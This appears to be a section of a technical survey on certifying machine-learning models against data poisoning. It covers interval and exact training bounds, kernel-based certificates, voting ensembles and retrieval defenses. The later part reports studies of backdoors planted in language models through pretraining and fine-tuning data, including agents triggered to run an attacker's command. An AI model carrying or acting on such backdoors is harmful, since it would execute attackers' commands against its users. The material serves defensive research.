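After the last step, the owner calculates the range of each label's score for a test input over all the final parameter intervals. If one label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the prediction is certified. The same final intervals work for every test input. To cover a backdoor attack, the owner also gives the test input an interval wide enough to include any allowed trigger.

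### One training step with one replaced example

An attacker who can replace a whole example might produce a gradient of any size, which would make the interval infinite. For this kind of attack, training must therefore clip the gradients, limiting each value to a fixed range. Attacks that make only small changes to features or labels don't require clipping.

Suppose an attacker may have replaced one example in a batch of 100, with gradients clipped to [−1, 1]. At worst, the replacement changes that example's gradient from −1 to 1 or the reverse. This changes the average gradient by 2/100 = 0.02 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

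The actual bound depends on the gradients in the batch. Suppose a parameter is at 0.5 and its 100 gradients add up to 20, with the smallest at −0.6 and the largest at 0.9. An ordinary step moves the parameter to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. The attacker can push it lowest by replacing the example with the smallest gradient with one whose gradient is 1, which raises the sum to 20 + 0.6 + 1 = 21.6. The attacker can push it highest by replacing the example with the largest gradient with one whose gradient is −1, which lowers the sum to 20 − 0.9 − 1 = 18.1. After the step, the parameter lies in [0.4784, 0.4819].

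Replacing *n* examples shifts the first step by at most 2*n*ακ/*b* when gradients are clipped to [−κ, κ]. Larger batches reduce this bound because the same number of poisoned examples has less influence on the average gradient.

The budget *n* applies to each batch separately. A certificate for one replaced example per batch also covers one replaced example in the whole dataset, but it allows for far more poisoned examples. The proof assumes that the clean examples stay in their original batches, so a planted example must not shift later examples into different batches.

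### Why the intervals grow

If each step could shift a parameter by 0.002 and these shifts simply added up, 1,000 steps could shift it by 2. The intervals usually grow faster than this, because uncertain parameters make the gradients of clean examples uncertain too.

Interval arithmetic can also exaggerate this effect. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and every clean example has the gradient θ − 1, so training pulls θ towards 1. Earlier poisoning has left θ somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a clean step moves 0.9 up to 0.91 and 1.1 down to 1.09, so the true range shrinks. Interval arithmetic instead widens the range to [0.89, 1.11]. It bounds the gradient between −0.1 and 0.1, then combines the lowest parameter value with the highest gradient, although the two can't occur together.

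The error compounds with each step. If the attacker replaces one example in every batch of 100 and training starts from θ = 1, the values θ could actually have after 40 steps span about 0.02, but the interval is about 0.86 wide.

The bounds for large networks are imprecise for other reasons too. The method combines the worst cases for every parameter, even though the examples that would do most damage to one parameter are rarely the ones that would do most damage to another. The final intervals therefore include many combinations of parameters that no attack could produce. The bounds also tend to loosen exponentially with the number of layers, and they are especially loose for classification with more than two labels. To get useful guarantees, Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual.

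### Results for interval training

Their four main experiments had the following settings.

| Task | Examples in dataset | Model | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Classifier using 32 summary features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons | 6,000 | 2 |
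| Steering angles from road images | 31,573 | Four groups of convolutional filters and layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 10,000 | 2 |

On MNIST, each batch contained the whole training set, so training took only three steps. Even so, the guaranteed accuracy under label flipping was never higher than that of Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models, and it was higher than that of Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifier only when few labels were flipped.

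In the retinal experiment, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to separate healthy from diseased eyes, using images they assumed were clean and leaving out drusen, the rarest condition in the dataset. They then fine-tuned only the final dense part of the network, with 3,000 possibly poisoned drusen images in each batch of 6,000. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy, but they could guarantee less of the gain as the number of poisoned images grew. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen images, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level the network had before fine-tuning. When the poisoning altered pixels by up to 0.02 instead of changing labels, this happened at about 500 images per batch. Beyond these limits, the network's owner can't prove that fine-tuning improved its accuracy.

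The backdoor guarantee was weak because either the network was sensitive to changes in test images or the bounds on its output were loose, not because of training. Even with no poisoned examples, allowing changes of 0.009 to a test image brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

The steering network predicts an angle, so the certificate is a range of angles rather than a label. Sosnin and colleagues again fine-tuned only the last layers, on a video with difficult lighting. The bound on the prediction error rose with the number of training angles that might be wrong, and it rose faster when each could be off by a larger amount. On the electricity data, wider and deeper networks also had looser error bounds.

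Calculating the intervals takes little computation compared with training thousands of models. It increased the time for a training step from 0.12 to 0.25 seconds on the electricity data and from 42 to 53 seconds on the steering data. The relative increase was largest on the retinal scans, from 0.10 to 0.96 seconds. Unlike voting, the method needs only one network, and it can show how sensitive an existing training procedure is. Judging by the MNIST comparison, voting is the better choice for an owner who is free to choose the learner.

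*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming, which solves optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. It also applies parameter bounds to data deletion requests. If a prediction is certified against the removal of any ten examples, retraining without ten particular people's records can't change it.

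### Solving the whole training run exactly

Even with tighter bounds on each step, a method loses information if it reduces the result to a separate interval for every parameter before the next step. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues, published in February 2026, avoids this by writing the attack, all the training steps and the final predictions as one mixed-integer program.

Each training example *i* has a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise. If the attacker may shift the features of up to *n* examples by at most ε, the program includes the constraints

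$$x_i - \varepsilon s_i \le \tilde{x}_i \le x_i + \varepsilon s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le n,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered example. An example with $s_i = 0$ has to keep its original features. Further equations link the parameters after each step to the parameters before it. If the network has neurons that switch on and off, another yes-or-no variable records the state of each one for each example at each step. The program then looks for the attack that causes the most errors on a test set.

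Because the equations connect the steps, the program can't combine a low parameter value with the gradient of a high one. In the example with a single parameter, it would find the true range of 0.02. However, the solver has to handle every step at once.

The solver searches for damaging attacks while proving limits on how much damage any attack could do. Suppose it has found an attack that causes five test errors and has proved that no attack can cause more than eight. If it runs out of time at that point, the limit of eight is still a valid certificate. If it continues until both numbers reach six, the answer is exact, and the solver has also found the worst attack. The method is therefore both sound and complete.

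The equations can describe networks with several layers, but all the experiments used a single linear layer. The datasets were Iris with two species (80 training examples), Diabetes (320) and Halfmoons (100), an artificial problem with two interlocking classes. Each run could use eight processor threads for up to an hour.

On Halfmoons, the solver proved the exact worst case only for fewer than six label flips. For larger budgets it ran out of time and returned a looser bound. Sosnin and colleagues sped up the search with a routine that swaps flipped and unflipped labels and retrains many models in parallel. For up to about four flips, this routine can try every combination. Halfmoons has about 4 million ways to flip up to four labels and 79 million ways to flip up to five, so the exact program handled only slightly larger budgets than brute force can.

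The method is more useful where brute force is impossible. On Diabetes, where the model predicts a number, the solver found the worst attack on training when up to 50 labels could each change by as much as 0.5. The attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. On Iris, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace up to eight examples with arbitrary ones, which gives infinitely many possible datasets. Training made four passes over the data in batches of 20. They tightened the program by describing the eight replacements separately, so the clean examples kept narrow bounds.

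In all these experiments, earlier methods that bound one step at a time could guarantee only 0% accuracy, partly because the datasets are small. One replaced example in a batch of 20 can shift the average gradient 500 times as much as one in a batch of 10,000. The interval method therefore needs large batches. The exact method needs small problems, and neither method yet certifies a deep network trained from scratch in the usual way.

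### Very wide networks

Training becomes easier to describe when a network's layers are extremely wide, as in the networks that Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly used for EnsembleCert. Each parameter then has to move only slightly for the whole network to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the way training on one input affects the output for another no longer changes during training. The neural tangent kernel gives this fixed relation for every pair of inputs:

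$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \rangle\big].$$

Two inputs have a high value if the same small parameter changes would move the network's output in the same direction on both. The average is over random starting weights.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use this to certify networks against label flips. If the network trains with a particular loss, the soft-margin loss, the infinitely wide version is equivalent to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. With two labels coded as −1 and 1, the prediction for input *t* is the sign of

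$$p_t = \sum_i y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i$ is a training label and training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant *C* by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

Flipping labels leaves *Q* unchanged, as it does the weights in linear regression. But here the $\alpha_i$ depend on the labels, so the effects of several flips don't simply add up. For every choice of labels, the learner solves an optimization problem, and the attacker looks for labels whose solution gives the wrong prediction.

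The learner's problem is convex, so any locally optimal point is optimal overall, and a fixed list of equations and inequalities describes the solutions exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the learner's problem with this list, which leaves a single optimization problem. It still contains products such as $\tilde{y}_i \alpha_i$, where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the possibly flipped label. Since $\tilde{y}_i$ can only be −1 or 1 and $\alpha_i$ can't exceed *C*, linear inequalities can express these products without any approximation. This gives a mixed-integer linear program with three yes-or-no variables per labelled example. If the original prediction is positive, it is robust when the smallest possible $p_t$ is above zero, and some set of flips changes it when that value is below zero.

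Sabanayagam and colleagues apply the method to graph neural networks, which classify linked records, such as scientific papers that cite one another, using both their features and their links. Such problems often have few labels, which keeps the program small. The team trained with 20 labelled papers from a two-class part of Cora-ML, a citation network. The table gives the percentage of predictions on 50 test papers that are guaranteed to stay the same when the attacker must use one set of flips against all of them.

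| Network | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Simplified version with linear activations | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Network that ignores the links | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The results often varied by six to ten percentage points between random repetitions, so the small differences between the two graph networks mean little. Ignoring the links between papers was more clearly a disadvantage, at least when one label was flipped. Information from linked papers seems to offset some of the influence of a wrong label. No type of graph network was the most robust on every dataset.

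Joint certification makes a large difference on this dataset. With four flips, an attacker can overturn any individual prediction of any graph network tested. But for the networks whose joint results Sabanayagam and colleagues plot, any single set of four flips leaves more than 40% of the predictions unchanged. A fifth flip barely changes this share, and they found similar plateaus on other datasets. They do not know the cause, but one possibility is that moderate attacks push the model towards giving every paper the same label, which would leave many predictions unchanged.

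The program is exact for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the output differs from the infinite version by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where *w* is the width of the narrowest layer. This bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The improvement is slow. Going from 100 neurons per layer to 10,000 reduces the expression from 0.46 to 0.09, and the actual difference also depends on a constant that may be large. If the infinite network's worst-case output is only just above zero, a real network's could be below it. A guarantee for a real network therefore needs a margin larger than the possible difference, and all of the reported results are for infinite width.

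In exchange, the certificate doesn't depend on one random set of starting weights, unlike those from the interval and exact methods. The same program also certifies support vector machines unrelated to neural networks, with no gap.

The method is limited to small problems because solving the program can take exponential time in the number of labelled examples. Sabanayagam and colleagues scaled it to graphs the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, another citation network. With 20 labels, there are only 1,351 ways to flip up to three, so it would also be feasible to retrain a support vector machine on each. The program is more useful with more labels or larger budgets. For problems with several classes, a simplified version that is sound but incomplete often gave the same answers as the exact one.

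Altered features are harder to handle than flipped labels because they change *Q* itself. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, by Gosch and colleagues, handles them with a related mixed-integer program called QPCert. QPCert can certify a test input against poisoned features or backdoors, but it is incomplete, unlike the method for labels.

### Barriers learned from poisoned training runs

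In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) give up certainty to try to handle larger networks. They ask how strongly an attacker can distort training images before test accuracy falls below a chosen level. They treat training as a system that moves from one set of parameters to the next, and apply a tool that control engineers use to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state.

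The tool is a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every possible set of parameters. It has to meet three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} B(\theta) &\le 0 && \text{for all starting parameters,} \\ B(\theta) &> 0 && \text{for all parameters with unacceptable accuracy,} \\ B(\theta_{\text{next}}) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(\theta) \le 0. \end{aligned}$$

If the third condition holds for every allowed distortion of the data, training that starts at or below zero stays there, so it can't end with unacceptable accuracy.

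Nobody can write down such a function for a network with millions of parameters, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as the barrier. They first train between 1,500 and 5,000 models on data poisoned at different strengths, and record each model's starting parameters, final parameters and accuracy. The barrier network learns to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. They then check the three conditions on a fresh set of poisoned training runs. If a check fails, they reduce the claimed poisoning strength and try again.

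The guarantee comes from the number of fresh runs. If more than a share ε of all such runs violated the conditions, the chance that $\hat{N}$ independent runs would all pass is less than $(1-\epsilon)^{\hat{N}}$. To keep this chance below β, the number of runs has to satisfy

$$\hat{N} \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With 1,800 runs and β at 0.01%, ε is about 0.5%, so the owner can be 99.99% confident that at most about 0.5% of poisoned runs violate the conditions.

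This statement covers runs drawn in the same way as the fresh ones, using the same kinds of attack. A real attacker doesn't choose an attack at random and may look for the rare case that fails. The proof allows for exceptions, so the method isn't sound in the sense used for the other certificates, although Taheri and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering the worst case. It is also unclear how much the barrier adds. If an owner trained 1,800 poisoned models without the barrier and found them all accurate enough, the same formula would give the same confidence that at most 0.5% of such models fall short.

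The table shows some of the results. "Observed limit" is the greatest strength at which the sampled models stayed accurate enough, and "certified limit" is the strength that passed the checks. For MNIST and the first two rows of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Taheri and colleagues report two accuracy levels for each setting, and the table shows one of them.

| Dataset and network | Images poisoned | Measure of change per image | Accuracy level | Observed limit | Certified limit | Allowed exceptions |
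|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | Largest pixel change | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 10% | Largest pixel change | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 90% | Overall change | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | Overall change | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | Overall change | 60% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.5% |

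The ResNets have about 11 million parameters, far more than the models in the exact method's experiments. The procedure took between 13 minutes and 2.3 hours across all the ResNet configurations. The certified limits are close to the observed ones, but this doesn't show that they are close to the true worst case, because a better attack could lower the observed limit.

Taheri and colleagues also report larger limits than RAB, the smoothing method of Weber and colleagues. On MNIST with 15% of the images poisoned, they certify 80% accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.15, compared with 0.10 for RAB. These limits aren't directly comparable, because RAB's guarantee covers every attack within its limit, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the votes, while the barrier method's covers nearly all of the attacks it samples.

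The barrier method bounds accuracy over a test set but does not certify individual predictions. It also covers only changes to features, so flipped labels require a different certificate.

A later version by Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, accounts for the randomness in ordinary training, such as random starting weights and batches. It too guarantees, with a stated probability, that accuracy stays above a threshold.

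### Attackers who adapt during training

Most certificates assume that an attacker fixes the poisoned data before training begins. But if a system keeps learning from its users, an attacker can watch the model and choose each new example in response. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study certificates for this situation in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. If training is deterministic and the attacker already knows the data, the starting weights and the order of the batches, watching reveals nothing new, because the attacker could have calculated every step in advance. Sosnin and colleagues therefore note that their assumption of a fully informed attacker includes one who changes objectives as the model develops. The interval method also covers an attacker who alters the same example differently on every pass, because it bounds each batch separately. Watching helps the attacker when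 training is random. Randomized smoothing, for example, assumes that the attacker chooses the data without knowing what noise the owner will add. An attacker who could see the noise first might cancel it, and the certificate would no longer apply.

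## Language models and web-scale training data

A language model is also a classifier. It takes some text, picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers pretrain the model on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets that teach it to follow instructions, use tools or refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to the pretraining data, so a useful certificate would have to cover at least as many planted documents as a real attacker would need.

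### How many documents an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

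Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the training that normally follows pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through both pretraining and the later stages. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the attack's success rates after the clean training.

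| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 responses | Ordinary string, single response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the planted command. This measure can be far higher than the rate for a single response. If a prompt produces the command 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries is

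$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%.$$

Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes one request, the 50.9% figure is more relevant, and it is still alarming. After the clean training, the poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

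In this setting, 250 documents had no effect in any run that used them. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and on the later training.

Testing a model after one stage of training may not show what it will do after the next. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied backdoors that were planted during fine-tuning and initially succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on unaltered data raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others, because the planted behaviour earned higher rewards.

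Clean data can also make poison more effective. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found the opposite in some of their experiments. A model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples were 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 16% on prompts with the trigger. Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model has no reason to link the bad behaviour to the trigger. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger lets the model learn that link. Checking each dataset separately could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when an owner combines them.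 Voting certificates avoid this problem because they assume a model may do anything once its training data contain a single planted example.

### An ensemble that could survive 250 documents

In partition aggregation, each planted document can narrow the winner's margin by two votes. To survive 250 documents, a prediction needs a margin of more than 500 votes, assuming that ties may go against it. Even with a unanimous vote, this takes at least 501 models, each trained on

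$$\frac{1}{501} \approx 0.1996\%$$

of the corpus. If the vote is 70% to 20%, it takes more than 1,000 models.

Souly and colleagues trained each of their largest models on 260 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Dividing those tokens into 501 parts leaves about 519 million for each, which at the same ratio would suit a model with only 26 million parameters. A larger corpus would allow larger models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 13 trillion tokens that Google used for a model with 27 billion parameters. Each of 501 parts would hold about 26 billion tokens, enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But the ensemble would have to run all 501 models, with some 650 billion parameters in total, for every token it writes, and it would have only the knowledge and skill that its small members can agree on.

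Voting is not a feasible defense against the 0.1% poisoning in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. That share is about 500,000 documents, so the ensemble would need more than a million models, each trained on fewer than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

The parts must also stay independent. If a developer removes duplicates across the whole corpus before dividing it, a planted document might cause a clean one to be removed from another part. A vocabulary learned from the whole corpus would have the same weakness. The developer would have to do these steps separately within each part or use data that the attacker could not have reached.

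### Stability and validity

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers can train hundreds of models on them with little compute. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore applies voting to this stage. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of one pretrained model on each part of the dataset. The copies vote on the first token, add the winning token to the text, and then vote on the next.

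Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. A text is stable if no poisoning within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such poisoning can produce a particular harmful output in its place. Suppose a bank's assistant writes "Send $200 to Ana". A stability certificate rules out every change, even a harmless one to "Transfer $200 to Ana", while a validity certificate might rule out only "Send $200 to Bob".

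For a single token, stability is the usual vote-margin certificate. Validity is often easier to guarantee, because the attacker has to make one particular token beat all the others. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 11 votes for "Sorry", eight for "I" and one for "Sure". Two switched votes could put "I" ahead, so the first word is stable against only one switched vote. To make "Sure" win, an attacker must switch at least six votes, even if "Sure" wins ties. Six switches would give it seven votes, and the other 13 could split seven to six between "Sorry" and "I".

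In general, let $V_c$ be the number of votes for token *c*, and let *t* be the harmful token. An attacker needs at least the smallest number of switches *e* for which

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\big(V_c - (V_t + e),\; 0\big) \;\le\; e.$$

The left side is the number of votes that the other tokens must lose so that none is ahead of *t*. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the smallest attack by taking votes from the leading token first, then from the top two together, and so on.

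Their printed formula doesn't subtract the harmful token's existing votes. If 400 of 500 models vote for a safe token and 100 for the harmful one, the formula gives 250 switches, although 151 would be enough for the harmful token to win. The error disappears when the harmful token starts with no votes. It is unclear whether the error affected the published results.

### From one token to a sequence

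A certificate for the tenth token is worthless if poisoning can change the second, because the models would then vote on the tenth after reading a different text. Ghitu and Wicker solve this by certifying every token in order. If the first *L* tokens are certified against $r_1, \ldots, r_L$ changes, the whole sequence is stable against

$$\min(r_1, \ldots, r_L)$$

changes. With a budget no larger than this, an attacker can't change the first token. The models therefore read the same text before voting on the second token, which the attacker can't change either, and the argument continues to the end. There is no need to divide the budget among the tokens, because each certificate already covers every dataset within the budget. But one close vote anywhere in the text weakens the guarantee for everything after it.

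For validity, the models receive the prompt followed by the beginning of the harmful sentence, and the calculation tests whether poisoning could make them continue it. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest certificate along the sequence. This is cautious, because an attacker needs every token to produce the whole sentence, so blocking any one of them would be enough to prevent it.

A validity certificate covers only the outputs on its list. If the list contains one dangerous sentence, a poisoned model might still produce a paraphrase of it. The certificate is therefore more useful when the model's owner can list every harmful output, as with a fixed set of tools.

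Voting on every token is slow because each vote needs the outputs of all the models before generation can continue. Ghitu and Wicker also tested voting on phrases of several tokens. With five-token phrases, this cut the work of certifying validity to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees. Longer phrases can weaken the certificates, because models may produce phrases with the same meaning but slightly different wording, which splits the vote.

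### Results for tool calls and preferences

In the largest test, an agent chose among 150 tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on each. They report that, for the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different tool. With 500 models voting, the guarantee cannot exceed about 250 examples, so nearly all the models must have agreed. As in other partition ensembles, an altered example counts as two poisoned examples. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

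Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but the ensemble took 150 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel could reduce this to 0.3 seconds but would take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, because the models can share the computation for the earlier layers. However, accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

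In a second set of experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. They split the training data into 20 parts and tested three models with between one and four billion parameters. With one poisoned example and the run-off between the top two tokens, they could guarantee only about the first eight tokens of a response on average. With nine poisoned examples, they could guarantee about one token, and the first token was stable for 42% to 62% of prompts.

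For validity at a budget of nine examples, the paper certifies that for 26% to 55% of individual prompts, the model's output cannot be made to start with the harmful response's first token. When 100 prompts shared one budget of nine, the certified share rose to between 93% and 99%, and the average length certified against the harmful response rose from eight or nine tokens to more than 20. The paper's headline claim of over 90% comes from this shared-budget result.

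That gain is surprisingly large, since sharing a budget of nine among the prompts changed the guaranteed share for first-token stability by less than one percentage point. The printed optimization problem for validity also contains a reversed condition. It lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the accompanying proof, corrupting those models achieves nothing. If the software has the same reversal, the figures above 90% are unreliable.

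In a test with real attacks that poisoned 10% of the preference data, the ensemble reduced the attacks' success rate from as much as 49% to below 6%. The certificates don't cover that much poisoning.

Other work on preference data changes the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses some of the comparisons. Its defense removes the pairs that could affect training most, or gives them less weight.

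### Documents retrieved at the time of a question

Many systems search for documents related to a user's question and give both to the model. An attacker can plant documents in the search results without changing the training data. A guarantee against this is easier to compute than one against poisoned training data, because a system typically retrieves 20 documents or fewer and no model has to be retrained.

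Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the first certificates for this setting in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their model processes each passage separately, and the system combines the results using common keywords or next-token probabilities, so a planted passage can affect only the result from that passage. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that this method discards too much information and works poorly for long answers.

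Shen and colleagues instead look for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. If this checker were perfect, the method would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove that, even with an imperfect checker, the method excludes all planted documents with high probability if at most a fifth are planted, there are enough documents and the checker's error rates are low enough. With ten documents, two of them planted, the checker must wrongly flag fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers as contradictory. Their checker misclassifies about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones, so the conditions may well fail in practice.

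Two more methods give guarantees that fall short of certifying the answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every planted document if most documents are honest and the planted ones look sufficiently different inside a separate language model. The paper acknowledges that not every false document will meet the second condition. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of the retrieved documents and requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of poison. With ten documents in groups of two, 28 of the 45 groups are clean if two documents are planted, but only 21 if three are. Its theorem limits how far poisoning can shift the numerical summary of the documents that the model receives, but a small shift could still change the answer.

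### What a trusted base model hides

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover the fine-tuning data in their tool-calling experiment and the preference data in their other experiment. In both, they assume the pretrained model is trustworthy. All 500 tool-calling models are fine-tuned from that model, so a backdoor from pretraining could survive in every one. The models might then vote unanimously for the attacker's tool, and the method would issue its strongest certificate for that call.

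The same problem affects the common shortcut of certifying a small classifier on features from a large pretrained model, as with CLIP features for nearest neighbours. Let φ be the pretrained model that turns an input into features, and let $A_\varphi(D, x)$ be the prediction for *x* after the small classifier has trained on those features. The certificate proves that

$$A_{\varphi}(D', x) = A_{\varphi}(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal{B}(D),$$

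with the same φ on both sides.

If φ is clean, the equation gives the full guarantee that the prediction is the one the owner would have obtained from clean labelled data, provided the changes are within the budget. If φ is poisoned, the equation still holds, but both predictions it compares rely on the poisoned features. It then shows that changes to the labelled examples didn't alter the prediction, but not what the prediction would have been with a clean pretrained model.

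A large certificate is not evidence that the features are sound. Suppose an attacker poisons the pretraining data, but not the labelled data, so that a stop sign with a certain sticker gets the features of a speed-limit sign. The labelled examples nearest to the stop sign are then all correctly labelled speed-limit signs, so the vote is unanimous and the certificate is as large as possible.

The shortcut makes sense when the labelled data are the weak point, for example when strangers supply the labels and the owner has good reason to trust the pretrained model. The owner needs to justify that trust separately. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned model files, as well as poisoned datasets, can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. An owner could combine the votes of classifiers built on several pretrained models, so that one poisoned model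 would control only one vote. But models pretrained on mostly the same web pages may all contain the same poison.

### A guarantee that includes pretraining

No one appears to have published a certificate that a language model's output would survive a realistic number of planted pretraining documents. The closest work is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Sinha and colleagues pretrained with differential privacy to stop it from memorizing private text. They warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning creates a false sense of security, because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. It also leaves the model unprotected against poisoned pretraining documents.

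The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and a tiny δ of about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Adding one sequence can therefore raise the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, apart from the small addition for δ. Suppose pretraining on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that issues a certain harmful command. After *k* planted sequences, the chance is at most about

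$$e^{2k} \times 10^{-6}.$$

This is 2.2% for five sequences but exceeds 100% for seven, at which point the guarantee is meaningless. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contain about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill at least 411 sequences.

Even one poisoned document could exceed the guarantee's limit, because Sinha and colleagues' training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately toward that limit. Certifying that a particular answer stays the most likely would be even harder, because the model's owner would have to estimate the answer's probability by repeating the whole pretraining run many times.

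The privacy guarantee also lowers the model's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.
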